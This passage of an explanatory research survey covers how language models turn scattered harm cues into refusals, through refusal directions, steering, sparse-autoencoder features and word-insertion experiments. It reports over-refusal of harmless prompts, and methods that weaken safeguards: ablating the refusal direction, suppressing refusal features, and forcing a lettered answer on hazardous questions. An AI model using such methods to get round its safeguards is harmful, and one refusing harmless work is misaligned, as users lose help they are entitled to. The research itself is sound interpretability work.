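# How language models combine scattered signs of harm into one decision to refuse or comply

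## Refusal as a decision over many cues, and the rules it might follow

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies that offer such a model as a chat assistant also train it to refuse, or turn down, some requests, mainly those that could help someone cause harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional training as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully with a safe prompt and refuse an unsafe one outright.

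The evidence for refusing or complying is rarely all in one place. A harmless question can contain a violent word, a forty-page document can have one harmful sentence in the middle, and a harmful plan can be spread over ten messages that each look innocent. A harm cue is any word, passage or turn that counts as evidence of harm. The model gives one answer however many cues a prompt contains.

A language model could combine cues into a decision to refuse in several ways. The strongest cue might decide the outcome alone. Weak cues might add up, or harmless text might reduce their effect, or the model might respond to a meaning that appears only when it reads the cues together. Each rule has its own kind of failure. A model that averages over its input will tend to miss a harmful sentence in a long document, while one that reacts to the strongest word will refuse a harmless question that contains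 an alarming word, an error researchers call over-refusal. Training rewards good answers without specifying any of these rules, so researchers have to infer the network's rule from its behaviour and internal activity.

### What counts as a refusal

Some models no longer choose only between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that points to safer alternatives. Their training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. With this training, a harm cue can make an answer less detailed without causing a refusal, and an experiment that counts only refusals would miss that effect.

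Experimenters also define refusal differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judge an answer by what it provides, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then carry out the task anyway. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, they found full compliance in 17% of answers and partial compliance in 4%. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count an answer as a refusal if any sentence in it says that the assistant cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. They would count an answer that opens with such a sentence and then supplies the material as a refusal, while Li and colleagues would count it as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic and declines nothing but leaves out everything usable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*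 (2026) instead uses a scale from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer.

The judge that applies these definitions is usually another language model. The one in Li and colleagues' study matched human labels on 95 of 100 test answers. Searching the answer for stock phrases of apology or inability takes less computation, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with a trained classifier on 450 answers to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Where all three human annotators agreed, the classifier matched them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of the answers, such as those that asked for clarification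 or stated a limitation and then helped in part. A gap of a few points between two papers' refusal rates can therefore come from differences in labeling alone.

### Refusal rates and log-odds

A language model ordinarily draws each new token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict of the whole set 92.5% of the time. Some of the instability is noise in the judge that labelled the answers,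 but it clusters where the boundary of harm is unclear. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the fifteen prompts about self-harm were.

It therefore makes sense to measure a refusal rate, the share of repeated samples in which the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues draw ten answers per prompt in most of their tests, which still gives a coarse estimate. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a small effect shows up only in an average over many prompts. Plotting the refusal rate against something the experimenter varies, such as the number or strength of cues, gives a dose-response curve.

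Rates have a second weakness, which is that they hide changes near 0% and 100%. Arditi and colleagues use a shortcut that avoids it and needs no generated answer. They look at the probabilities for the first token of the answer, add up those of the tokens with which the model usually opens a refusal, call the sum P, and take the log-odds:

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

The score is 0 when P is 50%, about −4.6 when P is 1%, and about −6.9 when P is 0.1%. A cue that raises P from 0.1% to 1% raises the score by about 2.3, although ten sampled answers would most likely contain no refusals in either case. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, uses the same score to detect shifts that don't show up in a yes-or-no count of refusals.

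The first token is only a proxy for the answer, though. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of a single opening phrase, and found it low even for prompts that the model does refuse. The form of the expected answer can also invalidate the measure. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, once in open form and once with four lettered options. In the lettered version, the models almost always picked a letter, even on questions that they refused most of the time in open form. The hazardous subject was the same in both versions, but the lettered one added the options and an instruction to reply with a letter.

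### Where the cues meet inside the network

For every token in the prompt, the network keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. With xᵢ for the vector at position i, one layer works in two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from the current token and the ones before it. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last positions can draw on the whole prompt.

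In a chat model, those last positions hold boundary tokens, the few tokens of a fixed template that stand between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. Their text is the same for every request, so any difference between harmful and harmless requests at these positions must have come from earlier tokens. The boundary tokens are therefore a natural place to look for the combined decision, and Arditi et al., Joad et al. and Zhang et al. all take measurements there.

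Arditi and colleagues found that the verdict has a simple geometric trace. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the residual stream at a boundary token over each set, and subtracted:

r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

The researchers computed one candidate direction for each combination of layer and boundary token. They kept the one that changed refusal most reliably on separate validation prompts and called it the refusal direction, r. They then tested r by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or removing it, to see how behaviour changes. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding r made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it sharply lowered refusal of harmful ones, which shows that the direction causally affects refusal.

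It is less clear what the direction represents. The same researchers call their paper "more of an existence proof" and allow that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. Other groups compute their directions from different contrasts. Epifantsev and colleagues subtract prompts that the model answered from prompts that it refused, while Zhang and colleagues compare the same prompt with a harm word and with a neutral word at its end. Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough or refusal needs several.

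Steering also produces dose-response curves, where the dose is a change to the network's internal activations. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which Gemma-2-9B, before steering, refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. They then added a refusal direction with increasing strength.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
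| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 49% |
| 30 | 89% | 70% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A small push toward refusal makes the model refuse more of the prompts it should refuse, but a large one makes it refuse everything. In signal detection theory, the large push changes the criterion (how much evidence of harm triggers a refusal) without improving sensitivity (how well the model tells harmful and harmless prompts apart).

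Researchers can also use the refusal direction to measure the refusal signal inside a model. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refuses in open form, Epifantsev and colleagues measured a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The lettered versions of the same questions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. In that model, at least, the internal signal had weakened along with the refusals. The pattern was much weaker in their other model, Qwen3-8B.

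A refusal direction gives only one number for the whole prompt, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features can show which kinds of evidence were present. An SAE splits an activation vector into a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Habibi and colleagues trained one with 12,288 features, of which 40 are active for a given token. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and people or language models label it by the texts that activate it.

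*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes the last step of the decision as a threshold rule. The model refuses if r̂ · x > τ, where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, r̂ · x is the projection of x onto that direction, and τ is the threshold. The rule is a simplification, but it is useful for locating the open question, which is how the network computes r̂ · x from cues scattered over the prompt.

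### Four candidate rules

Combining cues into a decision to refuse resembles multi-instance learning, an older machine learning problem in which each example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, point out that early work adopted an assumption suited to drug design, the first application, with no guarantee that it would hold elsewhere. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) sorts the field by two broad assumptions. Under the standard assumption, a single positive item makes the bag positive, which corresponds roughly to taking a maximum. Under the collective assumption, all items contribute, which corresponds roughly to taking an average. Because an assumption that suits one field may not hold in another, the rule that links cues to refusal has to be determined empirically.

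Suppose a prompt consists of n passages, c₁ to cₙ, and each passage cᵢ has a harm score sᵢ, which is 0 if the passage is harmless.

- The maximum rule uses S = max(s₁, …, sₙ). The strongest cue decides, whatever surrounds it.
- The average rule uses S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n. Harmless text lowers the score, an effect known as dilution.
- The additive threshold rule is a logistic function of a weighted sum: P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ − θ))). The weights w say how much each passage counts, and refusal becomes more likely than not once the sum passes the threshold θ.
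- The composition rule is P(refusal) = f(c₁, …, cₙ), where f depends on what the passages mean together and no list of separate scores can replace them.

Under the maximum and average rules, refusal becomes likely once S passes a threshold.

If one of four passages contains a cue that scores 4 and the other three score 0, the maximum is 4, the mean is 1 and the sum is 4. If the same cue appears among forty passages and the rest score 0, the mean drops to 0.1, while the maximum and the sum stay at 4. If one of the harmless passages is then replaced by a second cue that scores 4, the sum doubles to 8 and the mean to 0.2, but the maximum stays at 4.

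The logistic function can make refusal rates misleading about how cues combine. With all weights at 1 and θ at 6, the refusal probability is 0.2% with no cue, 12% with one and 88% with two. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the two cues reinforce each other's meaning. But the log-odds are −6, −2 and +2, so each cue adds 4. With θ at 0, one cue already produces refusal 98% of the time and a second can add less than two percentage points, so the additive rule can look like a rule that takes the maximum. Experiments that aim to distinguish the rules need to use prompts near the middle of the curve, compare log-odds, or do both.

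Combining cues can make a request look less harmful or more harmful than the cues do separately. A word for killing scores high alone but is harmless when the thing to kill is a frozen computer program. A message may mention a court order that keeps its writer away from a former partner, and a later one may ask for help with a surprise visit to someone. Neither is alarming by itself, but together they suggest that the writer may be planning to violate the order. Since f can be any function, the composition rule can fit every result, including those that fit the simpler rules. It is needed only where the simpler rules fail, which is when the cues stay the same but a change in their relation changes whether the model refuses.

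Habibi and colleagues tested something close to the additive rule on real activations. They picked 75 SAE features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts, fitted a weighted sum of them to the log-probability of a refusal opening, and applied a threshold. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On harmful prompts alone, with equal numbers of refusals and other responses, it reached 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the problem seems to be that what a feature implies depends on the rest of the prompt. One feature was active both for requests to write conspiracy stories and for a harmless office task with emails, and a weighted sum has to give it the same weight in both. These results are weak evidence against additive rules in general, because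 the features came from one middle layer of one small model, and a weighted sum of better-chosen features might predict refusal more accurately.

### How attention can imitate an average or a maximum

The architecture does not settle the matter, because a single attention head can behave like either of two rules. For the token that is gathering information, the head gives every visible token j a score eⱼ, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors vⱼ that the tokens supply:

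αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

output = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

If all scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the output is the plain mean of the tokens' vectors. If one score is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and the output is nearly that token's vector alone, as it would be if the rule were to take the maximum.

Between those extremes, the result depends on the length of the text. If one harm token scores 5 higher than every other token, its weight among 100 tokens is 148 / (148 + 99), or about 0.60, since exp(5) is about 148. Among 10,000 tokens, its weight is 148 / (148 + 9,999), or about 0.015. Its share of the output falls by a factor of about forty, though neither the cue nor the head has changed. A second harm token with the same score raises the total harm weight only from 0.60 to 0.75 among 100 tokens, but nearly doubles it among 10,000, as it would under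 an average.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a head's attention must spread out as the text grows if the gap between its highest and lowest scores can never exceed some δ. In a text of n tokens, no token's weight can then exceed exp(δ)/n, and every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They call a function sharp if its value depends on a fixed number of its inputs, as the maximum does and the average does not. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head picked out the right item at that size, but its weights drifted towards uniform as the sets grew.

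How soon this matters depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the same researchers measured an average gap of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 for Gemma 7B, close to the 5 of the worked example. But the widest gap in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a token that far above all others would keep more than 99% of the weight even among 10,000 tokens. A head with such a gap could therefore pick out a lone cue in a long document where an average head would lose it. The measurements come from program code, so they don't show whether any head reacts that strongly to harm.

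Other work treats the fading as a practical fault. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that it is why models fail to find the right item in very large document collections, and tries versions of softmax that adapt to length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero can keep the weight on each of k important tokens at 1/k however long the text becomes, provided that their scores are far enough above the rest.

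A transformer can implement all four rules, though not with a single attention head. The weights within a head always add up to 1, so it cannot compute a sum that grows with every cue. The residual stream can, because it adds the outputs of many heads and layers. An MLP can then apply something like a threshold or respond to a particular combination of cues.

Experiments can tell these rules apart by changing the prompt and checking whether the model refuses. The predictions below assume that each change has only its intended effect. This is hard to ensure because adding harmless text can also move the cue further from the boundary tokens or make the request seem more innocent.

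| Rule | Harmless text added around one cue | Second, equally strong cue added | One harmful request split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | No change | No change | Refusal falls, because no part scores as high as the whole |
| Average | Refusal falls | Refusal rises if the new cue scores above the current mean | No change if total score and total length stay the same |
| Additive threshold | No change | Refusal rises, most steeply near the threshold | No change if the parts' scores still add up to the original; a fall if splitting makes the parts look harmless |
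| Composition | No change unless the text alters what the request means | Depends on what the two cues mean together | No change as long as the model connects the parts |

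## What one added or replaced word does to refusal

The simplest way to test these predictions is to change one word of a prompt and measure the refusal rate again. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight open models from four families, with sizes up to 27 billion parameters. They designed every procedure on Qwen3.5-4B, then repeated the main tests on the other seven models.

### Adding a harm word that has nothing to do with the request

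The researchers selected 321 prompts from a set of 1,353 harmful ones, keeping only those that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time so that the refusal rate could still increase. The model refused the selected prompts 39% of the time on average. The researchers then inserted one word from a list of 99 harm words, such as "bomb" or "hack", at the start, middle or end of the prompt and changed nothing else.

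The model might take the stray word for part of the request. To guard against this, the researchers told the model in a separate chat that a word had got into the prompt by accident, and asked which one. They counted a prompt only if the model gave the right word with a probability above 90%. Of the 321 prompts, 55 passed this check with the word at the start, 105 with it in the middle and 267 with it at the end. Refusal on those prompts rose by 31, 19 and 33 percentage points respectively, close to the rises of 32, 18 and 30 points over all 321 prompts.

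The comparison across models used 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Adding a harm word at the end raised refusal in every model, by 10 points in the smallest (Qwen3.5-0.8B) and by 49 in the largest (Qwen3.5-27B). In all eight, the word had the least effect in the middle of the prompt. The largest model picked out the stray word in 127 of 129 prompts when it stood at the end, yet its refusal rate on those prompts still rose by 49 points.

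These rises are relative to the original prompt, not to the same prompt with a neutral word added, so some of the effect could come from adding any word that seems out of place. The researchers' other tests control for this by using neutral words.

### A shift that different harm words share

To find out what a harm word changes inside the network, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair consisted of a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They put every word at the end of every prompt and recorded the residual stream at the boundary tokens. For prompt p and word pair w, the shift is

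D(p, w) = (x with the harm word) − (x with the neutral word)

Subtracting the neutral version removes whatever comes from the prompt itself or from the mere presence of an extra word. The researchers then split the shift into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average shift over all prompts and word pairs, A(p) is the average shift for one prompt minus μ, and B(w) is the average shift for one word pair minus μ. The interaction, I(p, w), is the remainder specific to that combination of prompt and word pair. At the first of the two boundary tokens measured, μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the shifts, A(p) for 32%, B(w) for 15% and I(p, w) for 23%.

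The word-specific part is small because different harm words shift the network in much the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

If a harm word contributed a fixed amount in every prompt, as the additive rule says, the prompt and interaction parts would both be zero. Together they make up 55%, so the same word changes the network's state differently in different prompts. This doesn't refute the rule, because some of that 55% may lie in directions that don't affect refusal.

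The shared direction, μ, also predicts changes in refusal. When neither the prompt nor the word had been used to compute μ, the shift pointed the same way as μ 95% of the time. Even with the average effect of each prompt and each word removed, larger shifts along μ went with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 means exactly the same order).

### Refusal rises and falls with the dose

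Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along this direction. A dose of 1 adds the model's average shift, μ, at the two boundary tokens while the model reads the prompt. On prompts with a harm word added at the end, a dose of −1.5 lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, depending on the model, which undid 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. On the original prompts, a dose of +1.5 raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Half the dose changed refusal the same way, but by less, in every model. Adding random vectors of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

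A longer dose-response curve, measured on Qwen3.5-4B, uses prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark that look harmful but are harmless. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the refusal rates.

| Dose | Harmless prompts refused | Log-odds | Change in log-odds per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 67.1% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 85.7% | 1.79 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 88.6% | 2.05 | – |
| +0.5 | 91.0% | 2.31 | 0.53 |
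| +1 | 93.9% | 2.73 | 0.68 |
| +1.5 | 94.8% | 2.90 | 0.57 |

The log-odds of refusal change by roughly half a unit per unit of dose over the whole range, about what a logistic threshold predicts. So the last step, from the internal signal to the refusal, looks a lot like the additive threshold rule.

The same calculation shows that steering along this direction shifts the criterion but not sensitivity. At a dose of −3, refusal of harmless prompts fell by 21.5 points and refusal of harmful ones by only 4.1, from 98.6% to 94.5%. In log-odds the falls are nearly equal, at 1.3 and 1.4, so the larger percentage-point fall for harmless prompts is not a gain in sensitivity. This agrees with Joad and colleagues, who found geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including over-refusal. Steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between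 refusal and over-refusal.

### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by adding each one to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, then averaging the shift along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Most words scored slightly below zero.

They then checked whether the scores predict refusal on new prompts. They drew 40 words from across the table, including three from each of eight percentile bands that ran from the bottom 1% to the top 1%. They added each word to 64 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, that the model refused about half the time. The change in refusal rose with each band, from −16.5 points in the lowest to +36.7 in the highest. In the other seven models, each with its own table, the top band was 32 to 71 points above the bottom one, and the change rose in at least five of the seven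 steps between bands.

The percentile test is stronger evidence against the maximum rule than the first insertion test. Qwen3.5-4B refused the prompts in the insertion test only 39% of the time, so the inserted word may have been the strongest cue in some of them, and the maximum rule would then allow refusal to rise. In the percentile test, adding words from the bottom of the table lowered refusal, which no added word could do under a maximum rule.

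The average rule allows one word to raise or lower refusal, but it does not easily explain how large the change can be. Zhang and colleagues added ten high-scoring words, one at a time, to 20 ordinary harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time. These words raised refusal by 37 percentage points relative to neutral words. The ordinary prompts used for scoring words were 90 to 170 words long, so one extra word in a prompt of that length is about 1% of the text. It would need an enormous score to raise a plain average that much. A weighted average could still fit, since the word came right before the boundary tokens and may have counted for more there.

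An additive threshold fits these results best, but the experiments don't test its main prediction, that the effects of multiple harm words add up. None of them, including those in the appendices, puts two or more harm words into the same prompt. The steering doses show that refusal responds smoothly to the size of the shift, but not that two words produce twice the shift of one.

There is also evidence that a word's strength depends on the prompt around it. A second table for Qwen3.5-4B uses 40 ordinary harmless prompts. Within each table, the word rankings from two halves of the prompts agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93, but the correlation between the two tables is only 0.32. "Hack" ranks in the 99th percentile in prompts that already look suspicious and in the 49th in ordinary ones. "Gun" drops from the 98th to the 65th. An additive rule with one fixed score per word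 can't produce these changes in rank.

Context matters even more when the word is part of the sentence. XSTest pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming word, most often "kill". Depending on the model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along μ than a randomly chosen harmless one 94% to 99.8% of the time, so the network is not reacting to the word alone.

The stray words may also have been relevant to the model. When Qwen3.5-4B refused an ordinary prompt with a high-scoring word at the end, 98.6% of its refusals treated the word as part of the request. The model could identify the word as an accident when asked in a separate chat, but in the original conversation it seems to have combined the word and prompt into a new request, as the composition rule describes. The insertion tests therefore weaken the case for the maximum rule much more than the case for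 composition.

### Late layers write most of the shift

In Qwen3.5-4B, the harm word received slightly less attention weight than its neutral twin (7.17 versus 7.36, summed over 128 attention heads). Unlike the high-scoring token in the softmax example earlier, it doesn't work by attracting attention. The MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along μ, and direct attention to the word contributed 1%. Most of the rest came from a second type of layer in this model that also moves information between positions. Nearly all of the shift arose from layer 18 of 32 onwards.

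Attention still carries information about harm. The harm word gets the same weight as any other word, but the vectors that the heads read at its position distinguish harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, and later layers turn that difference into a push towards refusal. At the word's own position, most of the difference between the two versions of the prompt is specific to the word and barely predicts refusal. At the boundary tokens, the part shared across words is larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 on. Zhang and colleagues did this analysis on only one model.

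### Replacing a word that belongs to the request

A stray word at the end of a prompt is unusual, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced words that were a normal part of the sentence. They took harmless prompts that the models refused and swapped one content word for a synonym without harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by no more than 2. In a related test on harmful prompts, refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 points, but the share of harmful answers rose by 4 points at most.

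Replacing a word with a synonym can change a prompt's meaning, so two language models that had not written the replacements checked whether each new prompt still asked for the same thing. For the harmless prompts, one accepted 61% of the replacements and the other 79%. On the pairs that both accepted, refusal still fell by 2 to 16 points. So wording alone affects refusal, although some of the original drop came from changes in what the prompt asked. No humans checked the meanings.

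Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, ran a similar test in the other direction on six models, three of them closed. They gave each model 75 requests for film and television recommendations, told it that the user was a teenager, and counted how often it suggested something unsuitable, such as a film rated for adults. They then replaced a neutral adjective in the request with a harm-associated one such as "explicit".

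| Model | Unsuitable answers, original request | Unsuitable answers, with "explicit" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-12B | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 90.7% |

The alarming word made answers safer in five of the models, though the change for Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. In the two open models the researchers checked, much of the improvement came from refusals. Gemini 3 Flash's answers became less safe, and it mostly complied with the altered request.

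The new word also changes the request, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The original requests are more informative because their risk comes from the combination of a young user and an open-ended request, neither of which is alarming alone. A model that fully followed the composition rule would detect that combination without an explicit cue, but most of these models needed one.

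Misra and colleagues also copied the internal state at the changed word from one version of the prompt into the other, layer by layer, in two open models. Copying it in the early layers changed the models' answers, but by the middle layers it no longer did. They take this as a sign that the models rely on the word itself. The result would also fit a network that processes the word in the early layers and has moved the information to later positions by the middle layers.

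### Harmful requests without alarming words

A prompt's harmfulness can still affect refusal more than its vocabulary does. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful prompts with or without trigger words, 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and 8% of ordinary harmless ones. Trigger words could not raise the refusal rate for harmful prompts because it was already 100%. They did raise it in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

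The gap between 59% and 8% probably overstates the effect of words, since the alarming prompts came from XSTest and the ordinary ones from a general instruction dataset with a different style. The gap also comes from a small, old model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports an over-refusal rate of 13.2% for Qwen3.5-27B on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. *aiXamine* (2026) compares many recent models, most of which answer harmless questions readily. A few, including two open-weight models, score low on OR-Bench but do well on the other over-refusal tests.

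Kwon's results are easy to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who chose many prompts near the threshold, where a single word makes the most difference.

### How training ties refusal to keywords

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity to words. Kim and Kim (2026) come closer in *Refuse without Refusal*, because they trained models themselves and changed only the form of the refusals. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts. In one version, the answer to each harmful prompt opened with a standard refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. In another, the answer contained only the explanation.

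Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained with the standard refusals and 71% when trained on explanations alone. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 49% and 75%. Safety declined only slightly. Llama's compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful prompts and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

To find which words the trained Llama models depended on, the researchers removed parts of each prompt and measured how the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer changed. They then sorted the results by hand. The model relied mainly on a risky-sounding word in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected when the training data included standard refusals, compared with none when it included explanations alone.

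A more direct test used five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each run, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. They then gave the model 50 harmless questions for each keyword. In every run, compliance fell on the chosen keyword's questions, by 6 to 24 points compared with training on explanations alone.

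| Keyword | Compliance, explanations only | Refusal sentence tied to this keyword | Refusal sentence tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The drop was largest for "money", but compliance with those questions fell to 42% even when the refusals were tied to a different keyword. Only the last 6 points, or three questions out of 50, are specific to the word. For each of the other four keywords, compliance dropped only when the refusals were tied to that keyword. About fifty examples can therefore be enough to make a model treat a word as evidence for refusing, even in a harmless question.

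Repeating a fixed opening seems to be a large part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put the same polite sentence, which didn't mention refusing, before every explanation, Llama's compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the standard refusal. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal, compliance was 55%. One plausible reason is that the model can predict a fixed opening from a single word in the prompt, but must use more of the request to write an explanation that names the problem.

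Words unrelated to harm can become cues for refusal in the same way. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove the harmful part of each harmful prompt in a training set while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts. After fine-tuning only on refusals of the original harmful prompts, it refused all the cleaned ones. When ordinary harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of the cleaned prompts, and 45% of versions reworded until they had little in common with the originals.

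How often a model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on which harmless examples it was trained on. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 that they had built from the cleaned prompts. With the general examples, the Llama model refused nearly all the harmless OR-Bench prompts and 96% of a set of school maths problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 59% of the OR-Bench prompts and 1% of the maths problems. However, the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark, so the training that taught it to discount familiar wording also made it miss some real harm.

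## How harm features feed refusal inside the network

A harm word changes the network's state at the boundary tokens, and most of that change arises in the later layers. Researchers trace how the change gets there by following SAE features and similar units from layer to layer. At any step, the network could add up the cues, keep only the strongest, or respond to their combined meaning.

An attribution graph maps such a path for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its links estimate how much each feature raised or lowered later features and the probability of the next token. In the graphs for requests refused by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, features for particular dangers feed into a more general group of features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. These general features raise the probability of "I", the word that usually begins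 the model's refusals. The danger features are also active in ordinary text, while the harmful-request features respond mainly to users' requests in a chat. The model probably learns about kinds of harm from general text, then learns to connect them to refusal during safety training.

Some steps from harm features to refusal depend on how cues relate to each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to advertise cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Adding up the cues could explain this refusal if each substance counted as weak evidence of harm. Addition is a weaker explanation for another case, in which the name of a weapon and the request for instructions appeared in different parts of a conversation. Features for both were active, but the harmful-request features hardly responded until the model wrote a phrase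 that joined the two. The model could refuse at once when researchers switched on a feature for the joined meaning, but switching on features for the weapon alone never made refusal the most likely outcome.

This is what the composition rule predicts. However, each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show that a route exists but not how often the model uses it. The graphs also leave out how the model computed its attention weights.

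### Harm features upstream of refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a similar path on many prompts in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they took the ten SAE features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the first token of a refusal and kept the top twenty. They did this separately for seven categories of harm. Seven of Gemma's features and ten of Llama's were in the top twenty for every category. They treat these shared features as refusal features and the category-specific ones as harm features.

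Suppressing the common refusal features led to many more harmful answers than suppressing the specific harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. This is partly because the researchers held one set at its original values while they changed the other, so the harm features could not act through the common refusal features. In Llama, suppressing the harm features alone did very little, as one would expect if they affect refusal only through the common refusal features. In Gemma, it still had some effect, which suggests that the harm features also affect refusal in another way.

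Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the harm features, let the effect pass through the network, and measured the refusal features at the boundary tokens, where those features are most active. As a control, they suppressed a random set with a hundred times as many features.

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm features | 48% | 0.71 |
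| Gemma-2-2B | Random features | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm features | 51% | 0.37 |
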